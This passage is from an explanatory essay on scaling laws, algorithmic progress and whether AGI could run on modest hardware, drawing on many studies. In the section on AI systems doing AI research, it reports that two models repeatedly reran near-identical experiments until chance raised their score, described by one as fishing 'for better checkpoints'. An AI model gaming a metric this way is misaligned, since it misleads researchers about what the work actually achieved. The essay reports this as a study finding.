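Repeated attempts help only sometimes, even when a checker can recognize a correct answer. If a model makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of being right, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of any success is only about 0.1%. A model that is right 99% of the time has little to gain from more attempts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the more general point that answering-time compute helps most when the model is competent but still makes many mistakes.

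Measurements fit this description. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy rises steadily as the compute per answer multiplies, then levels off. It levelled off below about 10^16 FLOP on school-level word problems, and at much higher compute on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Extra compute did not help with problems that were too hard for the model.

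Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how the limit depends on size. They gave five models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, simple tasks of adjustable length, such as adding up a list of whole numbers from 0 to 100. The models could reason step by step before answering. Their chance of success fell roughly exponentially as the list grew:

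p = e^(−n/ν)

In this simplified version of the fitted formula, n is the number of items and ν measures how long a list a model can manage. For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. The formula therefore gives the smallest model about a 15% chance of adding 50 numbers correctly, and the largest about an 87% chance.

Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6. Larger models could handle longer lists but did not need noticeably fewer tokens to reach a correct answer. The main disadvantage of small models was therefore that they could solve fewer problems, even with step-by-step reasoning.

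### A different design can move the curve

Nearly all of these measurements come from transformers first trained on large amounts of human-written text or human games. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network, and showed how much the results depend on the architecture. An LSTM processes one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, while a transformer can directly access any earlier token in its input. With the same data and number of parameters, LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens, where there was more preceding text to use.

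Someone who had studied only LSTMs could have fitted a smooth curve to their results and concluded that predicting language with a certain loss required a certain number of parameters. The transformer then reached that loss with fewer, so the conclusion would have been wrong even though the curve described LSTMs accurately. A law fitted to transformers has the same limitation. It shows how many parameters are enough for that design to reach a given loss, but it doesn't set a lower bound for other designs.

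Changes within the transformer family can shift the scaling curve too. Meta estimated from a series of small models that its new training recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute to reach the same ability as its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick. Researchers have also tried to measure this kind of algorithmic progress across the whole field.

Other changes reduce the number of parameters a model needs but increase the computation. Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers that reuse the same weights several times in a row did slightly better for their number of parameters, but needed more computation per parameter. *Parcae* (2026) studied a newer version, in which a model passes its intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly. Running more passes when answering improved the model's predictions, but the gains levelled off near the number of passes used in training. A model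 can therefore save memory this way only if it is also trained with the extra passes, which takes more computation.

The addition test is a clearer example of a limit that comes from the learner rather than the task. Addition needs little machinery, as Yudkowsky's adding circuit showed, and a program of a few lines can add up a list of any length. The models in Laber and colleagues' study needed billions of parameters to do this even unreliably. Success can therefore vary smoothly with model size even when a tiny program can do the task. Most of the models' parameters served other purposes, though, so the result doesn't show that all of a language model's size is wasteful.

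### Does the need for size come from the world or from the learner?

How far a better design could move the curve depends partly on why the loss follows a power law. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists several possible explanations, most of them based on the structure of the data.

One of them is that a few facts and skills come up constantly, while a huge number rarely do. Words follow a similar pattern, called Zipf's law, in which the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that natural images also contain power laws.

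To see how rare facts could produce a scaling law, suppose that the kth most common fact appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.35, and that each fact takes the same number of parameters to store. A model with room for n facts does best by learning the n most common. Its remaining loss comes from the facts it leaves out, whose frequencies add up to a total roughly proportional to 1/n^0.35. The frequencies in this example were chosen so that the exponent would match the one Besiroglu and colleagues found for model size. Halving the remaining loss then takes about seven times as many facts. On this account, a large model is large because there are many facts to learn, and any other learner that had to hold the same facts would also need room for them.

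Another possible explanation for the scaling curves is the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways in which examples can vary. A learner that handles a new case by comparing it with similar known cases needs known cases close by. Halving the distance between neighbouring cases takes 4 times as many cases in two dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in ten. This need for examples depends on how the learner works as well as on the data. A table of planetary positions has to grow to give finer detail, but someone who knows the laws of motion can calculate any position from a few numbers. If the dimension of the data explains the curves, a learner that found more of the underlying rules might not follow them.

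The best evidence that the data matter comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measured how quickly the relationship between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. From these two properties, they predicted how fast the loss would fall with more data, without adjusting anything to fit the results. The predictions closely matched experiments on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) supports the same view by deriving a scaling law mathematically from word frequencies, under certain assumptions.

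This is good evidence that the text determines how fast such models learn. It is weaker evidence that every learner must learn at that rate, because Cagnetta and colleagues tested only transformers. Their theory also concerns the amount of data, so it doesn't explain how many parameters a model needs.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) presents a rival view, in which power laws can arise from general features of how networks learn, even when the data contain no power laws. It hypothesizes that a large class of networks share the same exponents, and that the architecture and the data change only the coefficients, such as A and B. The work it builds on predicts an exponent of one third for model size, close to the 0.348 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from Chinchilla's data.

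Even if no architecture in the class could make the curve steeper, a design with a smaller coefficient could be much more compact. With α at 0.348, cutting A to a tenth would give the same size penalty with about 750 times fewer parameters, reducing Chinchilla's 70 billion to about 93 million. Nobody has found such a design, and the fixed-exponent hypothesis doesn't settle whether one exists. Hoffmann and colleagues also wanted better exponents. They noted that both of theirs were below one half, a value that theory suggests for simpler cases, and urged developers of future methods to raise them.

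Even if the world's detail explains most of the curve, that detail is the kind that helps predict text. A model lowers its loss by learning to reason, but also by learning the names of minor footballers and the wording of common software licences. An AGI would need a great deal of knowledge, but it could look up many facts, as people do, instead of storing them all in its weights. Scaling laws average over both kinds of learning, so they cannot show how much of a model's size general intelligence would need.

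## How much of the progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms?

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same loss with less compute by using a better method. If AI had advanced mainly through better algorithms, performance at a fixed amount of compute should have risen quickly, and people with small computers should have shared in the gains.

### Turning better methods into saved compute

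One way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and track how much compute it takes to reach. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. On AlexNet's two graphics cards, that would cut training from five or six days to about three hours. They also cited Katja Grace's 2013 review of chess, Go and a few other fields, which found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware.

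Studies usually report how long it takes for the required compute to halve. If that takes h months, the requirement falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) in a year. For a halving time of eight months, the yearly factor is

2^(12/8) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.83

A job that needs 1,000 machines this year would then need about 353 next year and 125 the year after.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute required to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold saving per year. They gathered test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling formula in which each parameter and each token of training text counts for more the later a model came out. They took the rate of that increase as the rate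 of algorithmic progress.

If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute. The compute that developers actually used grew about a millionfold. Multiplied together, these gains make a factor of 22 billion, or a little over ten orders of magnitude, six of which came from compute. Ho and colleagues also calculated how much each change lowered the predicted error, averaging over every possible order of the changes. They attributed 60–95% of the reduction to larger models and more text, and 5–40% to better algorithms.

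No new model in the researchers' data matched an old one with anything close to 22,000 times less compute. They wrote that their work gave no compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones by using every modern innovation. Their method also couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

### Newer and faster estimates

Later estimates are mostly higher but no more certain. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, collected them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. One comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of ability. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of ability.

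| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with updated data | 3-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 64) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3-fold (95% interval 2 to 40) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (2 to 50 across families of models) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 16-fold to 60-fold |
| Ho's own guess for Epoch AI, counting all training | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |

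A critic of the 60-fold figure replied on the forum LessWrong that it depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match them with much less compute without being much better than the best methods of the time. The figure may be a fair guide to how fast other developers catch up with an inefficient leader, but that is different from how fast the most efficient methods improve.

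Estimating the rate of progress from a few data points can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that happened every month, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Parker Whitfill pointed out a weakness in the statistical approach too. Ho's 2024 model assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, and without that assumption progress could be as much as nine times slower. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

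Ho also found his own guess hard to reconcile with how little the models had visibly changed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out in late 2024, almost six years after GPT-2. At tenfold a year, it should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet both are transformers with fairly similar designs.

### Most of the gain appears only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing improvements by experiment. They began with ablations on a small transformer, undoing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested changes to the optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights), to how the network marks word order, and to several other components. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each.

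The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, would give a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied this by published estimates for changes they hadn't tested: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total was about 76-fold, and 22,000 is about 290 times that.

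Their second set of experiments suggested an explanation for the rest. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and compared how fast the loss fell as compute grew. It fell faster for the transformers, which needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTMs to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

Such a gap keeps widening when the two designs' losses fall as different powers of compute. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as compute to the power −0.06 for one design and −0.08 for another. The second design's advantage, meaning how many times more compute the first needs to reach the same loss, then grows as the first design's compute to the power 1 − 0.06/0.08, or 0.25. Every 10,000-fold increase in the first design's compute makes that advantage ten times larger, even if neither design changes.

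The gains from most other improvements did not grow with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and undid four changes made since 2017, the old and new versions improved at almost the same rate as they were scaled up. The only other change whose benefit grew with scale was the switch from Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between model size and training text to Hoffmann's, because the two recommend nearly the same split for small models but diverge for large ones.

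The following breakdown comes from extending the measured curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level the trend among notable models had reached by 2023.

| Improvement | Saving at 2023 scale | Does it grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | No |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | |

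Because savings multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms. On that basis, the first two rows account for 88% of the total. The full reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, an error in the slopes, or many small uncounted improvements might explain the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought as little as a 20-fold gain for someone who kept training models with only 10^16 FLOP. Cheaper hardware would have brought that person about a 32-fold gain over the same decade.

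*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses a hypothetical example to show how the usual method can count growth in compute as algorithmic progress. If developers had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models until 2025, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing. The usual method would have recorded steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody had improved an algorithm since the switch. Gundlach and colleagues' calculations also depend on the baseline. Compared with an LSTM, a fixed mixture-of-experts transformer seems to become 63% more efficient every year as developers scale it up, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so its yearly progress against that baseline is zero.

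One architectural idea accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain. This fits the view that AGI will rest on a few large insights, and fits poorly with Hanson's view that it will take thousands of small ones. But the idea helped far less on a small machine, which counts against a few insights being enough to put AGI on a desktop. Of the three hypotheses about AGI, the result best fits a simple learner that needs vast compute.

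### How well does the finding hold up?

The main weakness of the 352-fold figure is that it depends on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figure assumes that two curves measured on tiny models stay straight over at least another five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues concede that the result is sensitive to the difference between the slopes and that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture changes the slope, though one on speech also found a steeper curve for transformers. The finding that small models gained less than 100-fold is more reliable than the 352-fold figure because it is based much more on direct measurement.

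Scale-dependence also cannot explain all of the progress. Ho noted in his review for Epoch AI that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thought better data was a more likely reason. Beren Millidge had made the broader case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), citing the effort laboratories put into filtering text, writing new examples and generating more with models.

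Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly by training small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scoring them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10^19 FLOP, newer text cut the compute needed 12-fold, while newer recipes cut it only 3.7-fold. Moving both from 2019 to 2025 improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. At Ho's original rate, the gain would have been about 500-fold.

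Patel and Han warned against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Much of that work makes very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory, and a test on small models doesn't measure this benefit. They also suspected that careful data filtering helps small models most, because small models have little capacity to waste. If so, better data is the one kind of progress that favours modest hardware. It makes the design less compact in another sense, though, because someone has to find, write or select the data. The value of better data also supports Hanson's emphasis on content.

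Some of the improvement in small models also depends on large ones. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make it about three times cheaper each year to run a model of given ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of that improvement to distillation from ever-better large models. Stockfish's small network got its strength from Leela's much larger one in the same way.

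The essay also works through a case with known prices. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source project, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, which is about 600 times cheaper. The essay's rough split of the saving is

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

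These factors are guesses that fit the total, and other combinations would fit too. On this split, the learning method itself improved by about 26% a year, which is useful but far too slow to have let a desktop match a data centre.

### Can ingenuity stand in for compute?

A small team would have difficulty making up for its lack of hardware with better ideas, because testing an idea takes compute and a test on a small model can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas fail on weak models but work on stronger ones. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, for example, would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2. Correcting Kaplan's advice took hundreds of training runs, and KataGo's compute savings came after DeepMind had used the compute needed to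 show that the basic recipe worked.

This affects seed AI as well as human teams. Economists now estimate a number for AI research, r, that resembles the k Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear physics. If doubling all the research effort so far makes AI software 2^r times as efficient, progress can keep accelerating itself when r is above 1 and fizzles out when r is below 1. Estimates fall on both sides of 1. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho explained that faster recent progress raises the estimates. But they also credit researchers with gains that came from scaling up the transformer, which inflates them. He leaned against an explosive outcome but didn't rule it out. In another article, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate relies on weaker data than most people realize, and that experiments would do most to improve it.

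*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough training compute to use them. An AI whose software suddenly improved would then have to wait for more hardware. That would block the basement scenario, but it is unknown how close reality is to this extreme case.

AI systems that do research offer a more direct test, because experimenters can fix the compute and vary the researcher. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for how much its technique slowed training,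 apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described as a way "to fish for better checkpoints".

So ample compute did not make up for missing ideas either. Exposure to the idea was not enough by itself, because newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still fell short of its result. This evidence comes from a single task and from the AI researchers of mid-2026, which were improving fast.

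Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how much good judgement can increase what researchers achieve with a fixed amount of compute. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research and gave each researcher, human or AI, 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The researchers only chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each problem, and models were compared with the best attempt. A model that needs 20 hours to match the expert's 40-hour result has a multiplier of 2.

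Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match the best expert's 40 hours of experiments in about 17. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so judgement is quickly becoming a better substitute for experiments.

The quality of the final results rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The newer models mostly reach a good answer sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for originality and found no major component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent much. The problems were unusually well defined. When the experimenters hid the scoring rule on four of them, the multiplier of the slightly older Opus 5.0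 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems that could be chance.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, found a similar reliance on known ideas. They gave AI agents six standard problems, such as identifying bird species and forecasting the weather, and up to 24 hours on one graphics card. The agents matched or beat the best published human result in 10 of 72 trials, eight of them on the same problem. Of the methods they designed, 96.8% used only kinds of components found in earlier human work, and nearly half had the same overall design as an existing method.

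Good judgement therefore multiplies the value of compute, but so far the multiplier over a strong human is small. A team with a thousandth of its rival's hardware would need a multiplier far above 2.3. When the judgement comes from an AI, its thinking also uses compute. Making Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments seemed to raise its efficiency 1.38-fold, with a wide margin of error, and added 53% to the cost.

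### Tiny networks on hard puzzles

The most striking counter-evidence comes from two very small networks that did well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles François Chollet designed in 2019 to test whether a system can learn a new rule from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but language models did badly on them for years.

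In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. It has 27 million parameters, less than half as many as AlexNet, and was not trained on text. It combines a fast module with a slow one that guides it, and works through each puzzle repeatedly to refine its answer. Wang and colleagues reported that it solved 40% of the puzzles in the first version of the test, more than some much larger language models.

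ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, then tried the model on puzzles it keeps private. The model solved 32% of them, and 2% of the private puzzles in the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize also tested which parts of the model produced these scores. Replacing the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points. Repeated refinement mattered much more, since the first extra pass added 13 points.

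The network learns a separate label for every puzzle, so it can attempt a puzzle only after training on that puzzle's own examples. The team's most important finding was that when they trained it only on the examples from the 400 puzzles in the public test, it still solved 31% of them, compared with 41% after full training. Most of its ability therefore came from fitting the particular puzzles it would face, rather than from general skill it could carry to new ones.

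In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal simplified the idea further with her Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It beat its larger and more complex predecessor, as AlphaGo Zero had done in Go. She reported 45% on the first version of the test and 8% on the second, and ARC Prize measured 40% and 6% on its private puzzles.

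A small network can still take a lot of compute to train. This one makes many passes over many altered copies of each puzzle, which takes about three days on four H100s. At the chips' top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, that is about 10^21 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times what it took to train AlexNet. It is still less than a hundredth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and a small team can afford it.

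Larger systems soon did better on the harder puzzles. The winners of the 2025 ARC Prize contest solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, mainly with a 4-billion-parameter language model they had trained on a large collection of artificial puzzles. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a large general-purpose model, reached about 85%.

The tiny networks show that parameter counts taken from language models can greatly overstate what a particular kind of reasoning requires. They are the best evidence here that a new design can reduce the resources a task requires, and they did so on a test meant to resist memorization. But people wrote the training puzzles and chose to add rotated, reflected and recoloured copies, and each network could do only the puzzles it had trained on. Neither network was trained to learn many unrelated skills in one system, which is the harder problem for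 an AGI.

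## Is a large language model itself a compact program?

A large language model has much broader abilities than the tiny puzzle-solving networks. It also has an enormous number of parameters, but its core program is short.

### A few hundred lines of code

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has spent about ten years reducing language models to their essentials. His *nanoGPT*, from 2022, defines the network in about 300 lines of Python and trains it with about 300 more. It reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in about four days on eight Nvidia A100 chips. The code relies on PyTorch, a large software library that does the arithmetic and works out how to adjust each weight. His *microgpt*, from February 2026, does without PyTorch and fits the whole procedure into 200 lines of plain Python.

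The 200-line program learns from a list of first names and then invents new ones, such as "kamon" and "karai". It treats each letter as a token and represents it with 16 adjustable numbers. From these it computes three more lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the current letter's query by the key of each letter so far to get a score, then averages those letters' values, giving more weight to letters with higher scores. This step, called attention, is the only one that passes information between letters. A small network processes the result, and a final step gives the probability that each of the 26 letters, or the end of the name, comes next.

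Training on 1,000 names lowers the loss from 3.3, the level for blind guessing among 27 options, to about 2.37. The typical probability of the right letter rises from under 4% to about 9%. Karpathy wrote that the script contains the full algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency".

A chatbot takes more code, but still not much. According to Willison (2025), Karpathy's *nanochat* project has about 8,000 lines, including the code for a web page where people can talk to the model. Training for four hours on eight rented H100 chips costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold a simple conversation.

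### Hundreds of billions of weights

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, describes a leading model in unusual detail. The table compares that model with Karpathy's two smaller programs.

| | Parameters | Training text | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 4,192 | 1,000 names | An ordinary computer |
| nanoGPT | 124 million | A collection of about 9 billion tokens | 8 A100s for four days |
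| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,048 H800s for about two months |

DeepSeek's published code for running DeepSeek-V3 defines the network in fewer than a thousand lines, so the architecture is still short. But training is practical only if the code is efficient. The model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A plain Python program that did ten million operations a second would need about ten billion years. DeepSeek's engineers had to split the work among 2,048 chips, keep them all busy, and store most numbers in 8 bits without spoiling the training. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip just for communicating with other chips. The DeepSeek-V3 report credits about 200 people.

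Insights are harder to count than lines or people. Since Yudkowsky guessed in 2011 that AGI needed about ten more insights, language models have come to depend on attention, residual connections, better rules for adjusting weights, ways to keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range, mixture-of-experts designs, and reinforcement learning from human ratings and from checkable answers. That is about seven insights, though most have older roots and none is obviously as large as Pearl's work on causality. The count fits Yudkowsky's guess but is too flexible to confirm it, because Hanson could instead count the dozens of smaller inventions in DeepSeek's report.

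### Where the complexity sits

A short program can also produce something very complicated if it has complicated data to work on. The description length of an object is the length of the shortest known program that outputs it, including any data the program needs. A billion zeros therefore have a short description, unlike the results of a billion coin flips.

At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's weights fill about 671 gigabytes. They can also be described by the code, random starting weights and training text that produced them. Anyone with all three could in principle repeat the run and get the same weights, as long as the chips rounded every number the same way. The core code takes a few tens of kilobytes, and a short program can generate the starting weights. But at about four characters per token, the text takes up nearly 60 terabytes.

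A language model can compress that text. If it gives a token a probability p, a good encoding needs only −log₂ p bits to record that the token came next, so well-predicted text takes little space. The sender and the receiver don't need to have the trained weights in advance. They can start with identical untrained networks and train both on each passage once it has arrived, which gives them the same model for decoding the next one. The whole message then has a length of

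code + the sum of −log₂ p over all the tokens

Suppose the average loss is 1.97 nats per token, the value the corrected scaling formula gives for Chinchilla. That equals 2.84 bits per token, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 5.3 terabytes, more than a hundred million times the size of the core code and about eight times the size of the weights.

A short program and a dataset can generate the weights, but together they are longer than the weights. This description does not make an LLM compact, because nearly all the complexity is in the data. Most of that complexity is useless to the model, because 1.82 of the 1.97 comes from the unpredictability of text, such as which of two equally good words a writer chose.

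### How much a parameter stores

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much knowledge weights can store in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024). They trained models on invented biographies, so they knew how much information the text contained. For example, a birthday picked at random from 12 months of 28 days contains log₂ 336, or about 8.4 bits. Models of different sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. Reducing each weight to 8 bits barely reduced the amount stored.

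John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. As the researchers added strings, the total amount a model memorized rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorized individual passages until they reached their capacity. With more text, they memorized less of each passage and relied more on general patterns.

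If these rates hold for much larger models, DeepSeek-V3 can store between 170 and 300 gigabytes, or 3 to 6% of its compressed training text. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. If each of Cyc's 25 million facts and rules took 80 bits, a billion parameters could hold them all. A laptop can store either number of parameters, so the volume of general knowledge does not by itself mean that an AGI needs a data centre.

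The hard part is getting the right knowledge into the weights. When seven eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a website's name at the start of each useful passage recovered much of the loss, because the models learned which sources were worth remembering. Some of the size of today's models therefore reflects inefficient learning rather than the amount of knowledge to be stored.

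### Finding a system and running it

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, or 74 billion for DeepSeek-V3. Generating ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, takes less than a hundredth of the 100 trillion operations a second that Moravec estimated for the brain. Memory is the tighter limit. In March 2025 the Apple researcher Awni Hannun ran an updated DeepSeek-V3, with its weights reduced to 4 bits each, on a Mac Studio desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. It produced about 20 tokens a second.

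A desktop that does 30 trillion operations a second would need about 3,500 years to train DeepSeek-V3. So a person can own a machine that runs the model but could not feasibly have trained it. This doesn't show that Yudkowsky's guess about the desktops of 2008 was right, because they typically had about a hundredth of the memory required and DeepSeek-V3 is far from an AGI. But the gap between training and running the model shows that a single figure for "the hardware an AGI needs" can be misleading.

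Even the cost of the training run leaves out most of the search. DeepSeek estimated that its run cost $5.6 million, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour each, and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, most of it on experiments and other work rather than on final training runs for released models.

Once the search has produced a system, anyone with the weights can copy it. Sutton told Patel that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas a digital mind could learn once and pass what it learned to each copy. He thought this advantage would matter much more than learning from people. In the basement scenario, a small team could hardly find such a system without anyone noticing its data centre, but it could run or modify a copy that someone else had released.

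### Smaller models, narrower knowledge

The model size needed to reach a given test score has fallen quickly. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* compares the smallest models to pass 60% on MMLU, the collection of exam questions on which Chinchilla did well. In 2022 the smallest was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and in 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion. That is a 142-fold reduction in two years, or a halving every three and a half months.

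PaLM is a poor starting point, however, because Chinchilla had scored 67.5% in the same spring with 70 billion parameters. Measured from Chinchilla, the parameter count fell 18-fold, halving about every six months. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Chaojun Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared open models on several tests and estimated a halving time of about 3.3 months. All these figures probably make small models look somewhat better than they are, since developers choose training text with such tests in mind.

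Phi-3-mini shows that a small model can lack factual knowledge even when it does well on a general test. Microsoft trained it on carefully filtered web pages and text written by other models, and it ran on an iPhone at more than 12 tokens a second. It scored 69% on MMLU, close to the 71% scored by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On TriviaQA, which asks for obscure facts, it scored 64%, compared with GPT-3.5's 86%. Microsoft's researchers attributed this gap to the model's limited room for facts and suggested connecting it to a search engine. The measurements of storage per parameter support this explanation. Better training can improve a small model's reasoning, but it cannot make room for unlimited facts.

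Distillation makes the difference between skill and breadth clearer, because a smaller model could learn a skill that had taken a large model to find. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by using reinforcement learning to train V3 to reason. It also trained much smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 73% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition. Another model of that size solved 47% after DeepSeek trained it directly with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

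The smallest of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 29% of the competition problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large general model of the time that did not reason at length before answering, solved 9%. On four-choice graduate-level science questions, where guessing gives 25%, the small model scored 34% and GPT-4o 50%. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues had found something similar in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Small models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its confident style, which fooled human raters at first, but they barely improved on tasks that their training examples didn't cover.

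A compact model can therefore match, and sometimes beat, a much larger one at a chosen skill, but it is less likely to match the larger model across the full range of work expected of an AGI. Looking facts up could make up for part of the difference, but the system would then depend on a large external store of knowledge.

### Are LLMs a case of the bitter lesson?

Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that LLMs clearly use massive computation and are in some ways a classic case of the bitter lesson. But he said they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" and may reach the limits of the text on the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. LLMs would then be another example of an approach that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

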